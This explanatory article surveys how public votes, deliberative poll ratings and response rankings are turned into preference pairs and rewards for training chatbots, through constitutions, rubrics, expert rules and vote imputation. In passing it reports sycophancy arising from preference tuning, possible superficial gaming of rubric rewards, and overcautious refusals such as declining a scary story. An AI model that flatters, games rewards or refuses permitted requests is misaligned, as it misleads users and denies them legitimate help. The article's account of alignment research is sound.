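# Turning Public Votes and Ratings into Preference and Reward Data for AI Models

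## What has to be converted, and into what?

Since 2023, companies and universities have asked the public how AI chatbots should behave, such as whether a chatbot may use old conversations without telling the user, or whether it should protect free speech even when the speech is offensive. Participants answer by voting on short statements, scoring proposals on a scale, or rating and ranking actual chatbot replies. Standard training methods use comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, or a score for one response, so a developer can't train a model directly on votes about principles. To convert the public's answers into data these methods can use, the developer has to make a series of choices, many of which affect whose opinions count and how much.

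### What participants supply

The simplest input is a statement vote, in which a participant agrees with, disagrees with or passes on a short general sentence. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a consultation that the AI company Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. The organizers recruited 1,002 US adults to vote on Polis, a platform where participants judge each other's statements and add their own. One of the organizers' starting statements was "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organizers then removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant entries, leaving 275 statements.

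Votes of this kind form an opinion matrix, a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) marks approval with a 1, disapproval with a 0 and an unknown opinion with a star. In a large consultation, most cells hold stars because no one has time to read every statement. The table for the Anthropic consultation would have 275,550 cells, and the votes could fill at most about 14 percent of them.

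A deliberative poll collects scores from the same participants twice. *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains that the political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s to find out what a representative sample of the public would think about an issue if it had the time and resources to consider it. Participants fill in a survey, read balanced briefing materials, discuss them in small groups, question a panel of experts and fill in the survey again. Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held such a poll on chatbots in October 2023, with 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants answered in whole numbers from 0 to 10 or chose "no opinion", according to *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026).

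*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports how Americans rated a proposal that chatbots should use a person's past conversations to improve the service even if the person is not informed. The average score fell from 5.11 before deliberation to 4.15 after it. After deliberation, 51.8 percent opposed the proposal, 34.0 percent favored it and only about a tenth were in the middle, so the average suggests a mild reluctance that hardly anyone expressed. The method remains in use. *People Shaping AI*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a November 2025 poll of 503 people in the United States and India on AI agents that act on a user's behalf.

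Statement votes and poll scores concern rules, while ratings concern particular pieces of text. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to write their own prompts and rate the replies of up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that participants would not anchor on it. PRISM contains 68,371 scored responses from 21 models. A Likert rating is coarser than a slider rating because the rater picks one of a few labeled steps, often five, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

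Participants can also rank responses. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 of the original PRISM participants returned two years later, talked to four anonymous models side by side, and ranked the four conversations. They also rated the conversations from 0 to 100. Ratings contain more information than rankings. For example, scores of 90, 88, 30 and 10 give the same ranking as scores of 60, 40, 39 and 38. Ratings can be converted into a ranking but not recovered from one, which is one of the reasons the PRISM team gave for originally using a slider.

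### What training takes

The basic unit of training data is the pairwise preference, which consists of a prompt, a response that someone preferred and one that the same person rejected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM in which a participant asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. The participant preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change.

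Rankings and ratings convert easily into pairs. A full ranking of four responses gives six pairs. A choice of the best of four gives three, pairing the winner with each of the others, which is how *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) expanded 3,144 four-way choices into 9,432 comparisons. For ratings, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, compared the responses that one person had scored at the same point in a conversation. They recorded a preference whenever two scores differed, so 60 to 59 counts as much as 90 to 10, and they recorded no pair for a tie. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) needed one winner for each opening turn in PRISM. In the 482 turns with a tie at the top, it gave the win to whichever answer came first, then checked the results with those turns left out.

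Pairs alone do not score a new response. For that, developers fit a reward model, which assigns a number to any response, and they need an assumption that connects the numbers to people's choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses to it. The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", so the left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73 percent of the time,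 and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins about 88 percent. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves these probabilities the same, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, pairwise data can determine only the differences between rewards, not their absolute values.

To fit the model, developers look for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser of each recorded pair, that means maximizing the average of $\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. They usually start from a trained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single number.

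How well the formula suits the data depends on how many comparisons each item has. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts chatbot leaderboards with reward modeling. One public leaderboard had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, which is plenty for estimating one score per model. In reward modeling, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to learn which features of a text go with winning and apply that to responses nobody has compared.

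Sun and colleagues also state what the formula assumes about people. Every response has a single fixed utility. Each person's judgment departs from that utility by a personal bias, and the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, a close vote means that two responses have nearly the same utility and that personal biases divided the voters. Two groups with opposite preferences would produce the same close vote, but the formula has no separate term for them.

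The reward model is only a means of changing the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy. It is written $\pi(y \mid x)$: for each prompt, a probability for every possible response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The quantity to maximize is

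$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where the first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage. ($D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are.) Without the penalty, the policy can wander into odd text that scores well only because the reward model is wrong about it.

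Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that if a policy is the best possible one for the objective above, its probabilities reveal the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when developers subtract the reward of one response from that of another response to the same prompt. They can then put the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula and train on the pairs directly, with the same assumptions about people as before.

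Ordinary people's ratings can be used to train a model that people prefer. For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues used DPO to tune a small version of Meta's Llama model on the pooled PRISM preferences. In blind conversations, participants preferred the tuned model to the off-the-shelf version. Tuning on these preferences also made models wordier and more sycophantic (more inclined to flatter and agree), presumably because people reward those traits in a short test.

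### Where the two do not fit

PRISM had an advantage because its participants were already judging responses, whereas a vote on a statement isn't tied to any prompt or response. If 80 percent of participants agree that an AI should protect free speech, a developer still has to decide which of two replies to a question about immigration protects it better, a decision the participants never made. PRISM gives some reason for caution about inferring such decisions from votes. Its participants said in a survey how much they valued traits such as creativity or factuality, and later said how much the same traits had mattered when they chose a reply. The answers correlated only weakly, though Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the design of the task may be partly responsible.

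Cells can also be empty for different reasons. A Polis user may never have seen the statement. A participant in a deliberative poll has seen the question but may have no view on it. In Germany, 19.2 percent answered "do not know" when the Meta poll first asked whether chatbots meant for amusement should favor edgy responses, and 5.3 percent did so after deliberating. Goyal and colleagues treat "no opinion" as a missing value and leave those people out of the calculation for that question. They state that they assume this does not bias the result.

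Numbers from different people are also hard to compare. One rater's 70 may be another's 90, and the PRISM team concedes that slider scores are less comparable between people than rankings are. Sana and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing scores only within one rater and one conversational turn. This method loses strength of feeling, because a rater who finds a reply appalling and a rater who slightly prefers the alternative each contribute one identical pair.

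Groups differ in size, too. Polis sorted the participants in the Anthropic consultation into two clusters by how they voted, and one was nearly twice as large as the other. PRISM's raters are more often white, Western and educated than the world's population. Some raters also supply many more comparisons than others, so pooling the pairs without weighting gives those raters the most influence. Dividing each person's contribution by the number of pairs they supplied, as Sana and colleagues do, corrects for that but not for who took part.

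Disagreement is the hardest of these to handle, partly because most datasets cannot show it. If only one person judges each pair, nobody can tell whether the next person would have chosen differently. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced an exception, the Community Alignment dataset, which includes 2,582 prompts that were each annotated by at least ten people. Even with several judgments, a six-to-four split may come from opposed values, or from people who had no real preference and clicked on something. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. A developer would be wrong fairly often if they treated every split as a clash of values, or every split as noise.

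### A hundred participants and three responses

An invented case isolates the disagreement from everything else. Suppose 100 participants compare responses A, B and C to one contested prompt. Everyone reads all three, everyone has a settled preference and nobody makes a mistake, so there are no missing votes and no noise. Fifty-five participants rank A over B over C. The other 45 rank B over C over A. Voting rules pick different winners from this profile, and a reward model can fit it only by squeezing both camps into one set of scores, but the pairwise tallies are not in dispute:

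| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55 | 45 |
| A against C | 55 | 45 |
| B against C | 100 | 0 |

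## How does a public vote become a preference between two responses?

The hundred participants in the invented case had read all three responses, so a developer could count their preferences directly. When people vote on rules instead, someone still has to decide which of two responses better follows a rule. Developers have given that decision to an AI judge, the participants themselves, a formula built from participants' criteria, and experts.

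### From statements to principles to an AI judge

Anthropic's consultation is the best documented case. After moderation, Huang and colleagues had 275 statements to turn into a "constitution", a list of principles for training. The organizers had already used some judgment during moderation. For example, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot cannot do so.

They then ranked the statements by a consensus score, which multiplies the estimated share of agreement in one of the two opinion groups by the share in the other. The cutoff was 0.723, so a statement could pass with just over 85 percent agreement in both groups but would fail with 100 percent in one and 70 percent in the other. This cutoff depended on the length of Anthropic's existing constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas. The team went down the ranking until the public's list also had 95, because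 they thought training was more likely to work with a list of similar length.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticizes the process as a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants chose govern the model. This criticism is only partly fair, since the larger group could not pass a statement alone. But a participant who voted against a successful statement had no more effect on the final list than someone who never took part.

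Next the team merged similar statements. Ten statements about objectivity became four. One of the ten was that the AI should show concern for everyone as well as stick to facts, but the merged version kept only the part about facts. Merging stops an idea from counting several times just because several people submitted it independently, but it also discards the information that they did. In their 2023 account of the project, Huang and colleagues concede that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and they are not sure they made the right choice.

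Finally, they reworded each statement as an instruction for comparing two responses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The resulting constitution had 75 principles. This rewording turns a prohibition into a matter of degree. Participants agreed that the AI should not endorse torture, slavery or cruelty, and this became a principle to choose the response that "least endorses" them. If both responses endorse cruelty, the milder one is recorded as the preferred response. If neither does, the judge still has to pick one, though the principle gives no reason to prefer either.

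The judge is a language model, and the procedure comes from *Constitutional AI* (2022). For each comparison, a model writes two responses to a prompt. The software draws one principle at random and gives the judge the prompt, the principle and both responses as a multiple-choice question with options A and B. The judge assigns a probability to each option. Suppose it gives 0.45 to A and 0.15 to B, with the rest going to other possible words. These become 0.75 and 0.25 when rescaled to add up to 1. The rescaled probabilities form a soft label, a training target that records the degree of preference. A reward model then learns from these labels just as it would from human choices. In the original experiments, soft labels worked much better than labels that recorded only the winner.

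A label of 0.75 measures the judge's confidence, not the share of people who voted for something. A principle that barely reached the cutoff counts as much as one that nearly everybody supported. Developers also adjust these labels for reasons unrelated to the public. When the judge reasoned step by step before answering, its probabilities were always near 0 or 100 percent, so the original team restricted them to between 40 and 60 percent, which made the trained model less extreme.

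The margins of the vote are lost by this stage. Huang and colleagues considered drawing popular principles more often during training, but didn't. The consultation also doesn't settle how to trade principles off against each other. Participants voted on whether the AI should put the common good before individual rights, and on whether it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. The two groups disagreed, so neither statement passed and the constitution doesn't address the question. Principles that did pass can also conflict. One favors the response most likely to go along with a conversation "without filter", and another favors the response that least encourages unlawful acts. The judge is given one principle at a time, so it never weighs the two together. It may favor frankness on one prompt and caution on the next, and the reward model combines the results.

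The developer also decides how much the principles matter overall by weighting the harmlessness data, which comes from the constitution, against human judgments of helpfulness in the training mix. The first models answered "hey" with an apology for their harmful previous responses. Huang and colleagues traced this to the large share of harmlessness data and reduced its weight until the models were less annoying. They also used the same prompts for the public's constitution as for Anthropic's, which they call "likely a mistake", since some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to those prompts.

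A vote can affect a model in ways the voter didn't have in mind. For example, the public constitution included the principle "Choose the response that is least scary." When a user requested a very scary story about death, the model trained on that constitution declined, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. People who agreed that an AI shouldn't be scary may have been thinking of sinister machines rather than ghost stories, but nobody asked them which they meant.

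The model trained with the public constitution showed less social bias than the comparison model on all nine dimensions the team tested, and did about as well on language and math. But the team did not measure whether the model followed particular principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this for any model trained in this way.

### Asking people to rank the responses

A developer can do without the judge by showing participants the responses. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed up to 20 prompts on subjects where people can reasonably disagree about the best answer. They ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their choices. A developer could train a reward model directly on pairs taken from these rankings.

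This only moves the developer's influence earlier, because participants can choose only among the responses they are shown. OpenAI chose the prompts. It generated three of the four responses to represent different opinions about how best to answer, and took the fourth from its GPT-4o model. If none of the four takes the position a participant wanted, their top-ranked response is just the one they minded least.

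OpenAI used the rankings to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. This is the reverse conversion, from preferences between responses to written rules. A reasoning model had first ranked the same responses according to the existing Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

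The researchers then tried two ways of turning disagreements into new wording. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes, and the software kept those that brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the participants' reasons and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the reasons supported them. The second method was slower but caught things the first missed, such as the participants' concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest.

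Some of the 80 percent agreement may come from the ranking model's earlier training on data related to human preferences, and not from the Spec. Rankings are also a weak basis for rules, because they show only which of four texts someone prefers, and the developer still has to guess at the rule. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged each case in isolation. They might, for example, have preferred an erotic response without considering children's safety, which a general rule would have to cover. OpenAI also didn't ask them whether they endorsed the final proposals. The study concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research.

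### Asking people what a good response would contain

A ranking also doesn't show why a response won. Participants in the same study rated possible criteria for each response, and *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned these ratings into rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring a response. For each prompt, a participant saw six criteria and rated each from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant that a response should do what the criterion described, a negative rating meant that it should avoid doing so, and the size of the number showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, which no one else saw.

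Language models filtered out unusable entries, such as "Yes" and a criterion that required the response to both stay neutral and take a side. About 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained, an average of 15.4 per prompt, and many of them conflict. Hitzig and colleagues call this collection CoVal-full.

To score a response with CoVal-full, they add up the contributions of the criteria that it satisfies and divide by the highest score that any response could achieve:

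$$S(y) = \frac{\sum_i m_i(y)\,\bar r_i\,n_i^{1/4}}{S_{\max}}$$

Here $m_i(y)$ is 1 if response $y$ satisfies criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, $\bar r_i$ is the average rating of the criterion, and $n_i$ is the number of people who rated it. The fourth root gives extra weight to criteria with more raters, but with steeply diminishing returns. The fourth root of 16 is only 2, so sixteen raters give a criterion twice the weight of one. An invented prompt with three criteria shows the effect:

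| Criterion | Average rating | Raters | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cite evidence | +6 | 16 | 6 × 2 = 12 |
| Include a personal story | +8 | 1 (its author) | 8 × 1 = 8 |
| Lecture the user | −5 | 16 | −5 × 2 = −10 |

The best possible response cites evidence, includes a story and doesn't lecture. It scores 20 points, which is normalized to 1. A response that only cites evidence scores 12/20, or 0.6. One that only includes a story scores 0.4, and one that cites evidence but also lectures scores 0.1. In any pair of these responses, the one with the higher score is preferred. A developer could also use the scores as rewards.

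The fourth root decides which of the first two wins. If the formula used average ratings alone, the single author's 8 would beat the sixteen people's 6. If it added up everyone's ratings, the sixteen would win 96 to 8. Under the fourth root they win 12 to 8, so one person who feels strongly still has two-thirds of the influence of sixteen people who feel a little less strongly. The formula doesn't address whether one person's 8 really expresses a stronger feeling than another's 6.

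Averaging the ratings also hides disagreement. Sixteen people who all choose +6 produce the same average as twelve who choose +10 and four who choose −6. If eight choose +10 and eight choose −10, the average is 0 and the criterion contributes nothing, as if no one cared about it.

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new responses. They recruited 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new participants, and used 140 of the prompts. For each prompt, participants ranked the response that the crowd had originally ranked highest against two rewrites of it by a language model. The model wrote one to satisfy more of the rubric and the other to improve general quality, without seeing the rubric.

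When two responses had different scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers also averaged the participants' rankings into one crowd ordering per prompt. Scores from CoVal-full matched that ordering for 75 percent of pairs, and scores from CoVal-core, a shorter version, matched it for 76 percent. A rubric's agreement with the crowd can be much higher than its agreement with individuals. If 60 percent of people prefer response A to response B, a score that favors A matches the crowd ordering but mispredicts the other 40 percent.

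The same measure gave lower results on the original responses, 61 percent for the full version and 58 percent for the core one, even though the participants who wrote those rubrics had just read those responses. Hitzig and colleagues reply that the two sets are hard to compare, because the original study used four responses with a wide range of scores and the new one used three with a narrower range. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't explain the lower results. They also found that larger gaps between scores make preferences easier to predict, so the wider range should have given better results. The rewriting may have raised the new results, since one of the three new responses was designed to satisfy the rubric. The 75 and 76 percent are probably a poor guide to how well the scores would work on responses from other sources.

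CoVal-core keeps up to four criteria per prompt. A language model, with human review, rewrites negative criteria as positive ones, merges those that overlap, and selects a compatible set with the highest average ratings. Each selected criterion counts equally, so a response that satisfies two of four scores 0.5. The core version drops the ratings, the number of raters and most of the conflict between criteria. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version has one criterion for including relevant Islamic context and another for avoiding religious commentary unless the user asks for it, while the core version omits both.

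The selected criteria can seem to conflict. One parent wanted help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The core rubric for that prompt calls for a neutral tone without personal opinions and for affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones, which many people would consider incompatible.

Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views among their participants. The two versions order responses the same way about 90 percent of the time, but both are compared on how well they predict the crowd, so this comparison would hardly show the loss of a criterion that mattered only to a minority. The researchers recommend the scores mainly for diagnosis and research, and caution that a model trained to maximize them might learn to write long checklists that satisfy each criterion superficially.

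### Scores from deliberative polls

Participants in a deliberative poll rate proposals numerically, once before deliberating and once after. These ratings look closer to a reward than agree and disagree votes do, but they apply to proposals, not to model responses. Anyone who wants to train on them also has to choose which of the two sets to use.

Using votes from before or after deliberation can change which responses a developer rewards. Chang and colleagues report how often Americans thought a chatbot should tell users that they are talking to a bot. Before deliberation, the most popular option was to tell them in every response, with 33.6 percent. Afterward, that option fell to third with 19 percent, behind a notice when the user first registers (39 percent) and periodic reminders (37 percent). A developer using the first survey would reward responses that contain a disclosure, but one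 using the second might not reward anything, because a notice at registration is part of the app and not of any response.

A developer might use the later scores because they are better informed, which is the purpose of deliberation, or the earlier ones because most of a chatbot's users have not deliberated and may not recognize their own views in the conclusions of people who have. Deliberation may also change more than the average scores. Goyal and colleagues distinguish deliberation that shifts everyone's opinions in the same way from deliberation that changes who agrees with whom. If it changes who agrees with whom, the opinion groups found in the first survey may no longer exist in the second, and a developer who weights by group would have to identify the groups again.

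Many proposals also depend on facts that a judge comparing two responses can't see. The forum asked whether chatbots should be able to give offensive responses if users are informed, and a judge applying that proposal would need to know what the user had been told. It also asked whether chatbots designed for amusement should be edgy, and there the judge would need to know what the product is for. A third proposal, that chatbots may use past conversations, concerns data handling, and two responses might be identical whether or not the company had followed it. Even a proposal about the text itself, such as that chatbots should be "predictable and inoffensive by default", has to be rewritten and judged in the same way as a Polis statement. Its average score of 7.07 among Americans after deliberation could at most serve as a weight for the resulting principle, not as the reward for a particular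 response.

The companies involved have used the polls more loosely. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) describes the results as public feedback that complements input from experts and academics. The November 2025 forum on AI agents, which also involved companies such as Microsoft and PayPal, produced similarly general findings. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants supported agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks, were cautious about high-risk medical and financial ones, and wanted safeguards such as final approval by the user. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab presents the forum as a way to develop products that respond to public opinion. A product team can act on such findings without turning them into training data.

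Researchers have also used the difference between the two surveys as a benchmark. In *DeliberationBench*, 4,088 Americans discussed proposals from four earlier polls, including Meta's, with one of six AI models. Their opinions tended to move in the same direction as those of the people who had deliberated. The researchers do not recommend training models to produce these shifts, since a model might move people in the right direction by quite different means. One sign that the process differs is that opinions became less spread out after the original polls but slightly more spread out after the conversations with AI, although the difference from a control group was not statistically significant.

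### Letting the public choose the goals and experts the rules

All of these methods sometimes require participants to predict things they may know little about. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who compares two responses to a user in a health crisis. She wants the user to survive, so she picks the response she thinks will help most. If she is wrong about the medicine, her choice works against her own goal. She and another participant may also choose different responses because they disagree about medicine, even if they want the same thing.

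They write a person's support for a response as a sum over objectives:

$$\phi(h,a) \approx \sum_j \phi(h,j)\,\Delta p_h(j \mid a)$$

The left side is how well response $a$ fits what person $h$ wants. On the right, $\phi(h,j)$ is how much the person wants objective $j$, and $\Delta p_h(j \mid a)$ is how much the person thinks the response will raise the chance of achieving it. A vote on the response mixes the two. To separate them, Konya and colleagues ask the public only how much they want each objective, and use experts' estimates of how much the response will raise the chance of achieving it.

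They also criticize constitutions for leaving value judgments to the judge. Their example, "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", is one of the 75 principles in Anthropic's public constitution. To apply it, a judge has to decide what counts as good, which the public was supposed to decide.

The researchers tested their method on conversations about mental health. About 300 Americans proposed and voted on good outcomes, bad outcomes and values. GPT-4 drafted objectives from the statements with broad support, seven mental health experts revised them, and about 300 members of the public voted on the revised objectives. To pass, an objective needed more than 75 percent support overall and more than 66 percent in every demographic group, thresholds the researchers call "somewhat arbitrary". One objective that passed was that the user should gain a better understanding of the issue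 or diagnosis.

The experts then helped write between 9 and 27 rules for each of three types of conversation. For the objective about understanding, one rule was to try to include vetted studies or websites. Each rule received a weight, equal to the share of experts who thought it would help achieve an objective minus the share who thought it would hurt, averaged over all the objectives. A language model grades how well a response follows each rule, and the reward is the weighted average of the grades:

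$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_r g_r(x,y)\,w_r}{\sum_r w_r}$$

The grade $g_r$ ranges from −1, if response $y$ to prompt $x$ breaks rule $r$, to 1, if the response follows the rule, and $w_r$ is the rule's weight. Suppose two rules have weights 0.6 and 0.2. A response that follows the first rule and breaks the second scores (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5, and a response that does the opposite scores −0.5. A developer can use these scores directly as rewards or record a preference for the first response.

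Between 96 and 98 percent of participants supported each full set of objectives, and support was at least 92 percent in every demographic group. An earlier process reached only 76 percent support for a policy on the same subject. Konya and colleagues suspect that people agree more easily on objectives than on policies. That is plausible, but mental health is also an easier subject to agree on, since hardly anyone wants a user in distress to come to harm. On free speech or abortion, people disagree about the objectives themselves, so keeping only widely supported ones would leave little to pass on to the experts. The researchers leave conflicting objectives to future work.

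The rewards also matched expert judgment well. Experts rated 65 responses on how well they served the objectives, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.841 with the rewards. When the researchers gave every rule the same weight, the correlation was 0.833, so the exact weights made almost no difference in this small test. Participants had also ranked the objectives by importance, but those rankings had no effect on the rewards because the formula averages over objectives without using them. The formula also ignores how far an objective's support exceeded the threshold, much as Anthropic's constitution did. The researchers didn't ask the public to judge the responses that scored well, so the evidence for the last step comes only from experts.

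The first step also relied partly on estimates. The public submitted more than 1,000 statements, and only about ten people voted on each. A model predicted how all the other participants would have voted, and the researchers used both the predictions and the real votes to decide which statements had broad support.

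## What can be done about votes that were never cast?

Most large consultations have gaps like the ones that Konya and colleagues filled with predictions. In *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) describe a Polis discussion about regulating Uber in Taiwan. Participants submitted 197 statements, but the average participant voted on only about 11 of them. The largest dataset in their experiments had 1,000 voters and 1,719 statements, and they assumed that each voter would answer 20, or just over 1 percent.

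A developer can estimate the missing votes, which statisticians call imputation, or choose more carefully which votes to collect. Knowing why votes are missing helps with both.

### Why the gaps are not random

Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analyzed 6.5 million votes from 119 Polis conversations. The median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements, and its participants cast about 33 votes each. In 48 of the conversations, the median participant voted on 93 percent of the statements available to them, compared with 15 percent in 64 others. Yet the median participant cast a similar number of votes in both groups, 33 in the first and 27 in the second, and spent just under four minutes in each. People seem to give a consultation a few minutes regardless of how many statements it has, so extra statements mostly add empty cells to the vote matrix.

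Grossi points out that participants also join and leave while new statements keep arriving. Someone who leaves on the first day can't vote on a statement submitted on the second.

Polis itself also affects which votes are missing, because it shows one statement at a time and picks the next one in a weighted lottery. Gelauff worked out the weights from the source code:

$$\text{priority} = \Big[(1-p)\,(E+1)\,a\,\big(1 + 8\cdot 2^{-S/5}\big)\Big]^2, \qquad a=\frac{A+1}{S+2}, \quad p=\frac{P+1}{S+2}$$

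Here $S$ is the number of votes a statement has received, $A$ the number of agree votes and $P$ the number of passes. The values $a$ and $p$ are roughly the shares of agree votes and passes, adjusted so that both start at one half. The extremity $E$ is higher for statements that separate the opinion groups. The last factor is a bonus for new statements, which starts at 9 and falls to 3 after ten votes.

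The formula favors agreement over disagreement. If two statements have ten votes each and the same extremity, and everyone agreed with the first and disagreed with the second, their $a$ values are 11/12 and 1/12. The formula squares this ratio, so the first statement is 121 times as likely to come up next. With thirty votes each, it is 961 times as likely. A less extreme case matters more for minorities: a statement with two agree votes and eight disagree votes gets one-ninth of the weight of a statement with eight and two. Divisive statements get extra weight through $E$, as the Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly* explains, but $E+1$ would have to be three times as large to offset that ninefold difference.

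Passes also count against a statement. If the first three participants pass and the extremity stays the same, the weight falls to about one-eightieth of its starting value. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, says in *Comment Routing* that frequent passes suggest a statement is unclear, irrelevant or unfocused. But the project acknowledges a debate about whether people also pass on expert opinions because of their technical language.

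Polis hasn't always used this formula. It gave all statements equal weight until January 2018, and a bug made it do so again from March 2025 to July 2026. Anthropic's consultation came before the bug, so its participants would have seen popular statements more often. Gelauff suggests using the bug as a natural experiment. Among statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author, 81.7 percent drew more agreement than disagreement. One possible reason is that participants who keep seeing popular statements write more like them, and conversations from the bug period could show whether that is right.

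Some votes in the matrix were also never cast, because Polis automatically records an agree vote from anyone who submits a statement. Gelauff predicted each author's real opinion from their earlier votes and from how other people's votes on those earlier statements correlated with votes on the new one. This gave a usable score for 6,980 of 14,105 statements, and the author probably disagreed with their own statement in 18.5 percent of these cases. The estimate is rough because the method can misjudge individuals. It may also not be very sensitive, since on average it predicted only slightly more support for authors' own statements than for the next statement they voted on. One wrong vote could matter for a statement with only ten votes, though it makes little difference among hundreds.

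### Filling gaps with the average

The simplest estimate of a missing vote is the average of the votes cast on that statement, and Polis uses it. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) counts an agree vote as 1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. If six people agree with a statement and four disagree, the average is 0.2, and everyone who hasn't voted on it gets 0.2.

Polis uses the filled matrix to place participants on a two-dimensional map, then sorts them into opinion groups by position. To make the map, it first subtracts each statement's average from its column. This turns every filled-in cell into 0, so people who cast few votes land near the center whatever they think.

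To limit this, Polis leaves out most participants with fewer than seven votes and moves the others outward by multiplying each position by $\sqrt{C/C_p}$, where $C$ is the number of statements and $C_p$ is the number that participant $p$ voted on. Someone who voted on 32 of 128 statements ends up twice as far from the center. Small and colleagues acknowledge that this can push people too far early on, because Polis tends to show divisive statements first and even a few votes on those are already informative. They also found a bug that counted statements removed by moderators as if everyone had voted on them, which almost eliminated the correction in heavily moderated conversations.

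Grossi says that filling gaps with averages may seem crude. The method gives everyone the same estimate and ignores whatever else they said.

### Filling gaps from patterns in the votes

An invented example shows what the average misses. Five people vote on three statements, and Eva hasn't voted on the third:

| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | −1 |
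| Carla | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| David | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Eva | −1 | −1 | ? |

David voted exactly as Eva did on the first two statements, and he agrees with the third. Filling in Eva's missing vote on statement 3 with the average of the other votes, −0.5, would instead make her a mild opponent.

Matrix factorization makes use of such patterns. It gives each participant $i$ a short list of numbers $u_i$ and each statement $j$ a list $v_j$ of the same length. To predict a vote, it multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the products, written $u_i \cdot v_j$. It chooses the numbers that minimize

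$$\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{observed}} (x_{ij} - u_i \cdot v_j)^2 + \lambda\Big(\sum_i \|u_i\|^2 + \sum_j \|v_j\|^2\Big)$$

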